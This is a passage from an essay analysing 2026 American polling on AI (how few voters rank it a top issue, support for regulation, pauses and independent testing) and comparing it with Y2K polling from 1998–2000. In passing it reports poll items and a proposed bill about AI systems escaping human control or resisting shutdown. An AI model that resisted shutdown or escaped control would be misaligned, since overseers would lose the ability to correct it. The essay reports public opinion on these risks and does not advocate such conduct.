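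GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, used a better design in its *Appendix B* questionnaire. It asked people about global risks such as climate change and conflict between major countries, defining a global risk as one that could significantly harm at least one in ten people around the world. Each respondent saw five risks, drawn at random from a longer list and shown one at a time. A pollster could do the same with fraud, lost privacy, unemployment and human extinction, asking how likely each is and how bad it would be. The answers would distinguish people who think extinction is improbable from those who think it is likely but can't imagine it.

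### Why so many worry and so few bring it up

Gallup asks about problems facing the country "today", while most poll questions about AI concern the future. Someone who expects AI to eliminate millions of jobs by 2040 can reasonably name grocery prices as the biggest problem of 2026. In the Fox poll, 43% said AI makes no difference to their own lives, a larger share than said it hurts or helps. Rising prices are much harder to overlook. Khatib notes that gasoline rose 9.1% in September alone.

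People may also put a worry aside if they see nothing they can do about it. Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who feared losing work to self-driving trucks, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Voting is little help when neither party has a clear reputation on AI. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. Candidates therefore have little to campaign on in AI apart from data centres, so voters have even less reason to think about it at election time.

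These explanations assume that the concern is real and that something else keeps it low in people's rankings. But many people may not believe in the risk firmly enough for it to affect their priorities, and The Argument's poll allows a rough test of this. Of all voters, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 25% thought so but didn't put AI among their top two issues, which leaves about 2% who did both. So about 7% of the voters who thought extinction was likely put AI in their top two (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding could move either figure by a point or two.

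Voters who believed that AI will probably end humanity were therefore about as likely as other voters to treat AI as a leading issue. A firm belief that the danger was near should have made a large difference. Some of these voters may have been thinking of the distant future, and others may have felt helpless, but the near-zero effect is hard to explain unless many had agreed with an alarming statement and given it no further thought.

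But low salience doesn't always mean weak belief, because problems compete for attention. In Gallup's polling at the start of the pandemic, the share of Americans who rated economic conditions as poor rose from 9% in February 2020 to 42% in early May, while the share naming an economic issue as the country's most important problem rose only from 11% to 16%. Americans could see that the economy had collapsed, but they were thinking more about the virus. Similarly, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, mentions of the economy fell from 39% to 20% in about a month, although the economy had not recovered.

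AI competed for public attention in 2026 with a war, rising energy prices and widespread anger at the government. Some people who would have named AI in a quieter year may have named one of these problems instead.

### How quickly that can change

Political scientists have studied what makes the public rank an issue higher. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) used the term "focusing event" for a sudden, uncommon and harmful event that the public and officials learn about at the same time, such as an oil spill or an earthquake. A slow loss of entry-level jobs would not qualify, even if it eventually did more damage.

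The war with Iran fits that description. FOX 29's *Here's what most Americans say the country's top problem is* notes that Gallup's February 2026 poll ended before the United States and Israel struck Iran on 28 February. In that poll, less than 0.5% named war in the Middle East. In the next one, which began two days after the strikes, 5% did, and in April 8% did. The war also pushed up mentions of fuel prices, from less than 0.5% in February to 4% in May.

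Even a war involving the United States peaked at only 8% of mentions between January and September. AI's 1% looks less negligible next to that figure than next to the 73% who are concerned about human survival. The 2008 financial crisis had a much larger but slower effect. Economic problems rose from 38% of mentions in January 2008 to 86% in February 2009, as people lost jobs, homes and savings.

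Attention can also fade. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public interest in a problem often follows a cycle in which a dramatic event alarms people, they become eager to solve the problem, they discover how much a solution would cost, and they turn to something else, whether or not anyone has solved it. Abortion partly fits this pattern. AP-NORC found that 2% of adults listed abortion or women's rights as a priority in 2020, before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. The share was 16% in December 2024, after an election in which abortion was a major subject, and 4% a year later, although the ruling still stood.

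The warnings from AI companies in September 2026 seem to have had no comparable effect. Gallup's technology category stayed at 1% that month, though the poll began on 1 September, so many of the interviews probably came before the warnings. After the November election, AI was still at the bottom of Cygnal's list. Talk of a future disaster seems to affect public concern much less than harm people can see. Visible harm may also explain why voters in Jain's poll, who opposed banning automation in most industries, made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two that Jain describes as already the most exposed to AI.

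Even if AI caused a crisis, Gallup's technology category might stay low. People who lost their jobs would probably say "unemployment", just as many of those affected by the Iran war complained about fuel prices. If an attacker used AI to make a weapon, people might call the problem terrorism. To find out whether people blamed AI, a pollster would have to follow the open question by asking what they think caused the problem they named.

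## Support for regulating and slowing AI

Few voters made AI a leading issue in 2026, but nearly all Americans say they want rules for it when pollsters ask. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 91% of adults said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems, including 74% who said it was very important. Gallup asked a similar question in 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technological competition with China, and 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*).

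Results this high aren't very informative, because "guardrails" can mean anything from a warning label to a ban, and neither question mentioned any drawbacks. Support falls as proposals become more drastic.

### Rules, tests and a slower pace

Most Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of adults in June and July 2026, 68% held this view, while 22% said the government had done about the right amount and 8% said too much. Quinnipiac asks simply whether the government is doing enough. The share saying it wasn't rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026, according to the trend tables in Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

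People who use AI heavily or expect it to benefit the country often say the government has done too little about it. In Annenberg's polling, 63% of heavy AI users said this. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 43% of people who expected AI to be very positive for the country said the same in the spring, though this group included only about 90 people.

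Large majorities also support having outsiders check AI companies' work. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. When Gallup asked who should test AI systems before release, allowing more than one answer, 72% chose independent experts, 48% chose the government and 37% chose the companies themselves.

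Three polls found similar majorities saying that AI is moving too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share at 63% in February, with 19% saying the pace was about right, 2% too slow and 16% not sure. AP-NORC's September poll found 64% saying too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. In January, Fox News (2026) found that six in ten registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly.

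Pew and AP-NORC both found that 64% of respondents thought AI was moving "too fast", even though almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. If views didn't change between February and September, people who were unsure mostly chose "about right" or "too slow" when they had to answer. The 64% therefore probably doesn't include many undecided people who were just agreeing with a familiar complaint.

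When Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated." The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no opinion. A CBS News poll that month also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 77% chose slowing or stopping AI, 13 points more than the share who said "too fast" in the AP-NORC poll. Part of the difference may be because Quinnipiac gave safety as the reason for stopping and included a condition for starting again.

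### How many want a halt

Support for a halt depends mostly on which other options a survey offers. In the 2025 Bryson Gillette survey, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Respondents rated each approach separately, so they could support a pause and several milder policies too.

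The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes its June survey, in which likely voters chose between three policies, two at a time. The first would ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. The second would require companies to build in safeguards against extreme risks, such as AI helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control. The third would leave AI unregulated and hold users responsible for anything illegal they did with it.

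Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safeguards to the ban by 66% to 21%. If the same voters answered both questions, at least 42% chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over mandatory safeguards. These voters would accept a halt if the only alternative were no regulation, but would rather have safe development than none.

A bill proposed in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, much as biologists paused some genetic experiments in 1974. It would also ban AI that surpasses human cognition and resists attempts to shut it down. Common Dreams reports that more than two-thirds of likely voters backed the proposal in a poll of over 1,300 by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. The bill combines the pause, which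 is contested, with a ban that few people would oppose. In AIPI's poll, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

Some of the support for a pause probably comes from respondents' tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes. In the Bryson Gillette survey, an immediate pause was the second most popular approach among those who knew least about AI, yet 39% of the same group supported unrestricted development.

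The 21% and 30% figures better indicate how many Americans prefer a halt over milder measures, while the figures near two-thirds show how many would accept one. Fewer still want a permanent ban on AI in general, but 30% told Bryson Gillette that superhuman AI should never be developed.

### Differences between the parties

In the spring, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Harris would have done better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. AI regulation also had the largest share of people, 24%, who said Harris would have done about the same as Trump.

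The partisan gaps are far smaller when the question doesn't mention the candidates. Among these questions, the gaps are widest when people are asked to judge how things are going. Labow reports that in AP-NORC's September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. The gap was the same in Annenberg's summer survey, where 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little.

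Democrats and Republicans nearly agree on questions of principle. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters taken on 15–18 May, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans thought AI rules should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Most Republicans also said the government had done too little, and only 9% said it had done too much, although some who want strict rules may hesitate to criticize a Republican administration.

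Republicans and Democrats want some different things from regulation, however. In the same Fox poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. AIPI found that 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported controls on exporting AI to adversaries.

Pew found that adults under 30 had become more worried about AI than people in middle age, but polls differ on whether they are also more supportive of regulation. In Annenberg's survey, 74% of them said the government had done too little, slightly above average. In the Fox poll, however, 66% of voters under 30 put protecting the public first, compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over. Young adults may be less confident that regulation would protect them, but these polls don't establish that.

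### Distrust of those who would act

Americans want AI controlled but distrust almost everyone who could control it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup (2026) found that 27% had a lot or some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Harbath reports in *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that voters said by 54% to 15% that technology executives should stay out of politics entirely.

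Trust in the federal government is little higher. In Fox's January poll, 63% of voters lacked confidence in its ability to regulate AI properly. That share has hardly changed since 2023, when Joe Biden was president, so the distrust isn't only a reaction to Trump. In AP-NORC's September poll, 67% of respondents disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 31% approved.

Neither party benefits much from this. Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI. Roughly three in ten of each group trusted neither party.

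Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In a Fox poll of 1,001 registered voters on 12–15 December 2025, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

The industry came first in the May poll, with 54% saying it should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, which seems odd given how little the public trusts it. Some voters may think nobody else understands the technology well enough. "Responsibility" is also ambiguous, since someone who thinks a factory is responsible for its waste doesn't necessarily want the factory to write the pollution laws.

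This distrust helps explain why independent testing is so popular, since it doesn't require trusting either the companies or politicians. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, the top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with the companies building it fourth.

### What people would give up

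Opponents of regulation, including Trump, warn that strict rules would let China pull ahead. Pollsters have asked about this risk, or about slower progress in general, several times. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports one such question from the Axios Harris 100 poll. The table compares it with the others.

| Poll | Date | The choice | Caution | Speed or innovation |
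| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | Support or oppose independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% | 9% |
| Gallup, in Vigers and Lall | 2025 | Keep rules for safety and data security, or develop AI as quickly as possible | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News, in Balara | December 2025 | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
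| Fox News, in Balara | May 2026 | Put protecting the public first, or promoting innovation | 80% | 19% |
| Axios Harris, in The Daily Beast | 2025 | Companies get AI right even if progress is slower, or advance rapidly | 77% | 23% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Formal review, like that for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |

Caution leads by a wide margin in each of these polls, but most of the question wordings favor it. "Careful" sounds better than "rapid", and few people would argue against getting something right. Gallup asked about maintaining rules, which may have suggested that adequate rules already existed. It also combined AI safety with data security, one of the public's biggest worries about AI.

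The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI to China. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, but their support seems weaker than in Gallup's poll, where 79% of Republicans chose to keep the rules. Losing the lead to China was a more concrete drawback than the one in Gallup's poll, and it seems to have mattered more to Republicans.

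Many respondents may not think the United States has a lead in AI that it could lose. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in June, 36% of adults thought China was more advanced in AI and 12% thought the United States was. It also found 43% considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important, while 34% called it somewhat important. The 79% who told Gallup it is important for the United States to have the more advanced technology therefore probably include many people who don't feel strongly about it.

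The argument for competing with China on AI is more persuasive when China is presented as a danger. When people are asked to choose between safety and "staying ahead," they favor safety by a wide margin. A 2024 survey for America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, instead presented both options as risks to safety. A plurality agreed that the Chinese Communist Party leading the world in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development at home. The group concluded that the threat from China can soften support for restrictions. Even so, only a minority favored rapid development.

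None of these trade-off questions mentioned a downside that respondents would notice personally, such as higher prices or a longer wait for a medical treatment. Delaying medical treatments might change more minds than competition with China does. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 83% said curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts, while 60% said the same of competing with other countries. Among the risks listed, AI systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways ranked highest, with 64% calling it a good reason not to develop such AI.

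Safety rules could also lose support if voters came to believe that they were paying for them. In *Politico*'s poll, support for a local data centre fell by 14 points when people heard that it would add $5 a month to their bills. So the roughly 80% who choose caution are good evidence that Americans would accept slower progress in the abstract, but weak evidence that they would accept it on something they want.

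### Sponsors and their questions

Polls by advocacy groups have found no more support for AI safety rules than other polls have, though figures from advocates and companies deserve suspicion because both publish polls to persuade politicians. In AIPI's survey, support for federal oversight ranged from 59%, for testing the most capable models for national-security risks, to 78%, for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. Quinnipiac, Gallup and Fox, which don't campaign on AI, got between 80% and 86% on the questions in the table. AIPI attached a counterargument to many of its options, which may have lowered its figures.

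Other advocates were less careful about question order. In its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, first asked people whether AI could soon be used dangerously, for instance to develop nuclear weapons or blackmail users. The next question was whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them.

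The sponsor made more difference to polls on whether states should be allowed to regulate AI. In November 2025, TechNet (2025), a trade association of technology companies, published a poll in which 71% preferred a single national policy and 29% preferred "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". The wording of the second option makes state regulation sound chaotic, and the poll recorded nobody as unsure.

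In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked state AI regulation for ten years, and opponents of the ban polled voters about it. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media, reported in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* that 59% of voters opposed the provision. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. In a YouGov survey of 763 voters for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, 55% opposed the ban and 18% favoured it, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025).

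A company lobbyist could therefore correctly tell Congress that the public wants one national policy, and a campaigner could correctly reply that the public opposes stopping the states. Annenberg, which had no stake in the dispute, found in early 2026 that 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% were unsure. In an AIPI poll, half of voters chose a compromise that would leave states free to regulate AI until Congress passes a law, while 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely and 16% would bar them from regulating AI. Most Americans seem to prefer national rules but don't want to give up state rules before the national ones exist.

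### What governments and companies have done

Policy so far matches the public's milder preferences better than its stronger ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws from the budget bill, in line with the polls. California then required the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. But companies write those frameworks themselves, while 86% of Americans support independent standards. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 comes closer, requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Companies have also taken some precautions voluntarily. In April 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) notes, Anthropic gave only a vetted group of partners access to Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit flaws in common software.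 Some federal proposals that June would require companies to submit their most capable models for review before release, while others would make this voluntary. Voters in AIPI's poll preferred required government review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. None of these steps requires a company to develop AI more slowly, although 77% of adults in Quinnipiac's poll wanted AI companies to slow down or stop.

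## Y2K: what Americans expected between 1998 and 2000

Y2K had a fixed date, unlike the dangers Americans see in AI, which may never arrive, so pollsters could repeat the same questions as the date approached. In the final year, Americans heard much more about Y2K and became much less afraid of it.

### The date fault

Early programmers stored years as two digits because computer memory was expensive. They wrote 1965 as 65, and their software treated every year as starting with 19. To find someone's age, a program subtracted the year of birth from the current year. For a person born in 1965, that gave 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999, but 00 − 65 = −65 in 2000.

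Depending on the rest of the program, a negative result could stop it or lead to a string of further errors, according to The New York Review of Books. A program that dropped the minus sign would calculate a 35-year-old's age as 65, which might be worse, because 65 is a believable age and nobody would notice the mistake. Banks used the same subtraction to check whether a loan was due or a credit card was still valid.

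A computer that read 2000 as 1900 would also have got the calendar wrong. 1 January was a Monday in 1900 but a Saturday in 2000, so a timed lock could have opened an office at the weekend. The computer would also have missed 29 February, because 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. A year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

Some microchips built into equipment had the same fault, so people worried about machines they didn't think of as computers. MacGregor's *Public response to Y2K* (2003) describes newspaper predictions that ranged from a day or two of trouble at the bank to failures of financial markets, electric power, telephones and food distribution. Early in 1999 a special Senate committee expressed concern about emergency telephone lines, health care and public transport, according to Government Executive's *The Millennium Spin* (1999). The President's Council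 on Year 2000 Conversion, which coordinated the federal response, posted rebuttals of wilder rumours online, assuring people that nuclear missiles would not launch by accident and that pacemakers would not stop.

### Who raised the alarm

The first warnings came from people who worked with computers. Peter de Jager, one of the best known, recalls in an oral history from Columbia Engineering that people laughed at first. He says he became "the fear monger" once they realised the danger was real.

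Deseret News (2000) names several of the most vocal people, from varied backgrounds, who were warning about Y2K by the end of the decade. Ed Yourdon, a programming expert, wrote the bestseller *Time Bomb 2000*, which some credited with making businesses and governments work harder on the bug. It also suggested that Americans might give up baseball after a massive failure. The historian Gary North had run a Y2K website since January 1997, and the television evangelist Jerry Falwell made a video called *A Christian's Survival Guide to the Millennium Bug*. Dennis Grabow, a Chicago stockbroker, predicted a recession lasting years and invested people's money in a hedge fund created for Y2K.

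Some of the pressure for louder warnings came from Congress. The Senate committee's spokesman complained in 1999 that federal agencies had told the public too little, and asked why the President wasn't on television talking about Y2K. The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, described the task as finding a balance "between being Paul Revere and Chicken Little".

### Fear fell as attention rose

Gallup asked the same questions five times in the 13 months before 2000, for *USA Today* and the National Science Foundation. The table gives percentages of adults. For each of the last three polls, Gallup interviewed just over 1,000 people by telephone, with a margin of error of 3 points.

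| Date | Expected major problems | Expected minor problems | Expected no problems | Expected major problems for themselves | Had heard "a great deal" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9–13 December 1998 | 34 | 51 | 10 | 14 | 39 |
| 5–7 March 1999 | 21 | 65 | 12 | 9 | 56 |
| 25–29 August 1999 | 11 | 71 | 15 | 7 | 64 |
| 18–21 November 1999 | 12 | 71 | 14 | 3 | 70 |
| 16–19 December 1999 | 7 | 70 | 21 | 3 | 67 |

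Until August, opinion shifted mostly from expecting major problems to expecting minor ones. The share expecting no problems at all grew slowly, then rose by 7 points in the final month.

The decline may have started before this series did. Gallup's *Most Americans Calm And Collected* (1998), a poll of 1,003 adults that June, found that 48% expected major problems and 20% expected major problems for themselves personally. But the poll offered only two answers, "major problems or only minor problems". In December, Gallup added "no problems at all", which made "minor" the middle answer and may have drawn some people away from "major". Part of the drop from 48% to 34% could therefore be due to the wording.

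Other polls had similar results. A CBS News poll in July 1999 found that 18% expected major problems, between Gallup's March and August figures. An Associated Press poll in December, which YouGov cites, found that 5% expected major problems, 69% minor ones and 23% none.

Americans also became less likely to expect particular systems to fail. Between December 1998 and mid-December 1999, the share who thought failures likely dropped from 63% to 34% for banking and accounting, from 46% to 27% for air traffic control, and from 36% to 22% for emergency telephone lines. These answers need careful reading, as do those to Gallup's two differently worded questions in December 1999, on which 7% and 37% expected major trouble. In mid-December, 15% thought it likely that nuclear power or defense systems could fail and cause a major accident, but only 7% expected major problems of any kind. At least 8%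 therefore thought a major nuclear or military accident likely without expecting major problems, presumably because they had agreed with an item on a list without much thought.

Banking was always the system people most expected to fail, although the Senate committee said in September that financial companies would be ready. Gallup (1999) compared the committee's conclusions with its own August results and found that the public disagreed most clearly about banking. But Gallup's question mentioned "errors in employee paychecks", so someone who expected a few late payments could have said yes. In another Gallup survey, reported in May, eight in ten people with bank cards expected to use them at cash machines, supermarkets and petrol stations on 1 January, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans Shrugging Off Predictions of Y2K Nightmare* (1999). An electronic banking network, which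 had an interest in keeping customers calm, paid for that survey.

### Y2K was not a national priority

Gallup asked an open question in May 1999 about the country's most important problem, and no category in the results covered Y2K or computers. Gallup's *Americans Have Grown More Concerned in Past Year About Education and Taxes* (2000) reports that 17% named crime, 8% the conflict in Kosovo and 7% school shootings. The 12% whose answers Gallup grouped as "other non-economic" may include a few who named Y2K.

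Pew Research Center's *June 1999 News Interest Index Final Topline* (1999) provides a stricter check because it lists even answers that fewer than 0.5% of people gave, such as terrorism and AIDS. Pew asked 1,153 adults nearly the same open question, and Y2K isn't on that list either. Only 6% of answers were grouped as "other". By then more than half of Americans had heard a great deal about Y2K, and somewhere between 11% and 21% expected it to cause major problems, but hardly any brought it up when asked the open question, much as hardly any bring up AI now.

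Both polls date from the middle of the year, so Y2K could have become more important to people in the autumn. The nearest later evidence is Pew Research Center's *December 1999 News Interest Index* (1999), in which 1,073 adults named the most important news event of the year. Y2K came near the bottom, next to the loss of a Mars probe. People may not have counted Y2K as an event because it hadn't happened yet, but 74% also said 2000 would be just another year on the calendar.

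### Why people grew calmer

Americans became more confident during 1999 that computers would be fixed in time, which Gallup credited to official reassurance. Agencies, utilities and banks had spent months telling people that repairs were going well. In August 1999, 81% of adults were confident that the federal government would upgrade its computers in time, up from 68% in December 1998 (Gallup, 1999). Confidence rose from 82% to 91% for large companies and from 68% to 83% for local governments.

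Americans' views of other countries support this explanation. The President's Council had reported that most foreign countries were well behind the United States, and Americans' confidence in foreign governments hardly changed, going from 48% to 49% for developed countries and from 18% to 19% for less developed ones. On 28 December 1999, 70% of adults told Gallup that major problems were likely abroad, almost twice the share who expected them at home. If people had just become bored with Y2K, they should have stopped worrying about other countries too.

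Reassurance explains the later part of the decline in worry about major problems better than the earlier part. Between December 1998 and March 1999, the share expecting major problems fell by 13 points, but confidence in the federal government rose by only 5 points, confidence in large companies rose by 3, and confidence in small businesses didn't rise. Most of the gain in confidence came between March and August, when the share expecting major problems fell by another 10 points.

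CBS News' *CBS Poll* (1999), a survey of 722 adults on 13–14 July, found that just over half thought the problem would not be fixed by the end of the year, including 56% of people with access to a computer and 40% of people without one. In January, half the public had thought it would be fixed by then. This change is harder to reconcile with the idea that news of repairs calmed people.

The CBS and Gallup results may both be accurate, because CBS asked about the whole problem and Gallup asked about one kind of organisation at a time. A person could trust the federal government and the big banks and still doubt that every small business would finish its repairs. In the CBS poll, 62% of respondents expected only minor problems.

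Many Americans seem to have concluded that the repairs would be incomplete but that the remaining faults would only be a nuisance. They also came to expect a shorter disruption. Gallup (1999) found that the share who thought any problems would last for months or longer fell from 49% in December 1998 to 24% the following November. News coverage could have led them to these views. If so, people who had heard a great deal about Y2K should have expected less trouble than people who had heard little, but none of these polls compares the two groups' expectations.

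In late April 1999, sales were slumping at an Idaho store that supplied survivalists with several years' worth of dried beans and other food. Its owner, Steve Portela, told Scripps Howard News Service that "all of the news has been good" and "the fears are falling off."

### What people planned to do

Americans' plans to prepare for Y2K did not rise and fall with their fear of it. The table shows the percentage who said they would probably take each precaution on Gallup's list, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

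| Precaution | December 1998 | March 1999 | August 1999 | November 1999 | Mid-December 1999 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid flying around 1 January | 47 | 54 | 43 | 55 | 51 |
| Get confirmation of bank balances and other financial records | 65 | 66 | 51 | 58 | 48 |
| Stockpile food and water | 26 | 39 | 36 | 40 | 42 |
| Withdraw a large amount of cash | 31 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 21 |
| Buy a generator or wood stove | 17 | 24 | 14 | 13 | 12 |
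| Withdraw all their money from the bank | 16 | 15 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

Fewer people planned drastic steps as the date approached, but more planned to store food and water. Most of that increase came before March, when fear was already falling.

The government advised people to prepare as if for a winter storm, with food, water and medicine for several days, some extra cash, and a car's tank more than half full. In mid-December, 75% of respondents told Gallup they would fill the tank, the most popular precaution on its list that month. A Washington state agency gave more worrying advice, telling foster parents to plan for disruptions to power, water and food (McCullagh 1999, *Feds' PR Can't Dispel Y2K Jitters*). An official there thought power cuts could last up to three days.

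Others planned to store food because they worried about how their neighbours would react. In a December poll of 515 Chicago-area residents for the *Chicago Tribune*, 40% planned to stock up on bottled water and 34% on food. The Los Angeles Times' *Poll Finds Chicago Residents Anxious About Y2K Woes* (1999) reports that many respondents expected no computer problems but wanted to be ready in case other people emptied the supermarkets.

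Extra food was also an inexpensive precaution, since people could eat it later. In *Most doubt Y2K crisis, but many prepare*, Conte (1999) interviewed Bobby Owens, an analyst at an Alabama electricity company, who was sceptical of doomsayers but still planned to buy $100 worth of bottled water and canned goods. Pat Long of Cincinnati, who was putting aside food and firewood, reasoned that the worst result of being overcautious would be less grocery shopping later.

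Officials feared the public's reaction more than they feared some of the computer faults. Catherine Woteki, the Agriculture Department's head of food safety, thought panic buying in the last weeks of 1999 was probably a bigger problem than any small disruptions from Y2K. The Federal Reserve ordered an extra $50 billion in banknotes in case people withdrew their savings. John Koskinen, who led the President's Council, warned that if 100 million Americans did the same thing in one week, they would cause the shortages they were afraid of. He planned to take the last flight from Washington to New York on New Year's Eve to show confidence in air travel.

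The figures for flying probably exaggerate how many trips people cancelled, because someone who never flies in early January could truthfully tell Gallup that they would avoid flying then. Vince Wesley, a 68-year-old sign painter, told Conte that flying was the one thing to avoid, then added, "I probably wouldn't be on an airplane anyways." Other questions produced lower figures. In June, 36% of 815 adults told Scripps Howard and Ohio University that they would avoid commercial flights around 1 January, and in an earlier *Time*/CNN poll a quarter said they would not fly on New Year's Eve.

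### What they did

CBS News' *Poll* (2000) surveyed 707 adults on 2 January 2000, and 61% said they had made no preparations for Y2K. About a quarter had stocked up on food or water, the most common precaution.

Answers to Gallup's open question predicted this much better than answers to its list. In mid-December, 20% said unprompted that they were stocking up on food, and 20% said they were stocking up on water. Gallup had said in November that the open question would probably be the more accurate guide to behaviour. Its 28 December poll was also close, with 63% saying they were unlikely to change their behaviour or take special precautions because of Y2K.

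Some people may have played down their preparations once the date passed quietly. Only 16% told CBS they had been very or somewhat worried about serious problems, although 29% had told Gallup two weeks earlier that they were very or somewhat concerned about Y2K. Worry about "serious problems" is a stricter measure than concern about Y2K, but embarrassment could explain part of the difference. Memories seem to have faded further since then. In a 2024 YouGov survey of Americans aged 30 and over, just 7% recalled stockpiling, though some respondents had been only five years old in 1999.

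A quarter of adults was about 50 million people. They could have emptied many store shelves if they had all shopped on the same day, but they had months to shop, so stores could restock.

### Where the fear was intense

Each time Gallup asked Americans in 1999 whether Y2K would cause major problems, minor problems or none, at most 21% said major. By mid-December only 4% described themselves as very concerned. Some people did panic, but Y2K is popularly remembered as a national panic. "In 1999 people were really freaking out," according to the headline of Michigan Public's *Y2K seems like a joke now* (2024).

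The most frightened people were concentrated in particular groups. John Miller, a regional director of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, said that claims of impending disaster came from some local militias, anti-government groups and churches. While the agency held a workshop in Denver on modest preparations, more than 100 vendors at a nearby exposition sold generators, water filters and freeze-dried food. Yourdon moved to a solar-powered house in New Mexico. In the same state, members of a church in Rio Rancho stocked up on food together. One of them, John O'Farrell, cited the ants in Proverbs that prepare for the off-season.

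The federal Y2K hotline took more than 100,000 calls in its first three months. About a tenth of the callers showed significant anxiety or panic, according to the contractor's project director, and some accused the operators of making excuses for the government. People who call a hotline are likely to be more worried than most, so the share among the public was probably lower.

Milder worry was more common and varied between groups. In an Associated Press poll of 1,008 adults in July 1999, women were more likely than men to plan to store supplies, and Black Americans were more nervous than Americans overall. People aged 65 and over were twice as likely as those under 35 to expect no problems.

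Reporters had reason to seek out the most frightened people, who made better stories than a family storing a few extra cans of food. *The Year We Noticed Y2K* (1998), an article in *Wired*'s news service, joked that by late 1998 every technology reporter seemed to be writing about survivalists and describing their 500-gallon propane tanks and assault rifles. Such people were easy to find, since even 1% of the country's adults was about 2 million people. Readers could reasonably conclude from these stories that other people were panicking. In YouGov's 2024 survey, a majority remembered most other people being concerned about Y2K, but few remembered being very worried themselves.

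By the last week of 1999, Americans were more worried about terrorism than about computer problems. In Gallup's poll of 28 December, 61% thought a terrorist attack was likely in the United States over New Year, and 37% thought major computer problems were likely. That day, Seattle cancelled a public celebration because of the terrorist threat.

However, 59% of Americans told Gallup that the warnings about computers were necessary precautions, while 38% called them unnecessary overreactions. At least 22% of adults must therefore have considered the warnings necessary without thinking major problems were likely.

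## Whether Y2K was averted or exaggerated, and what follows for AI

Very little went seriously wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree about why. Some think programmers fixed a dangerous fault in time, and others think the fault was never very dangerous. In 2026 several writers called fear of AI the new Y2K, mostly meaning that it will look foolish in a few years. The comparison supports that prediction only if the fear of Y2K was foolish.

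### How programmers repaired the dates

The obvious repair was to find every two-digit year in a program and widen it to four digits. The idea was simple, but The New York Review of Books called the work a "huge and tedious undertaking" because programmers had put dates in so many obscure places.

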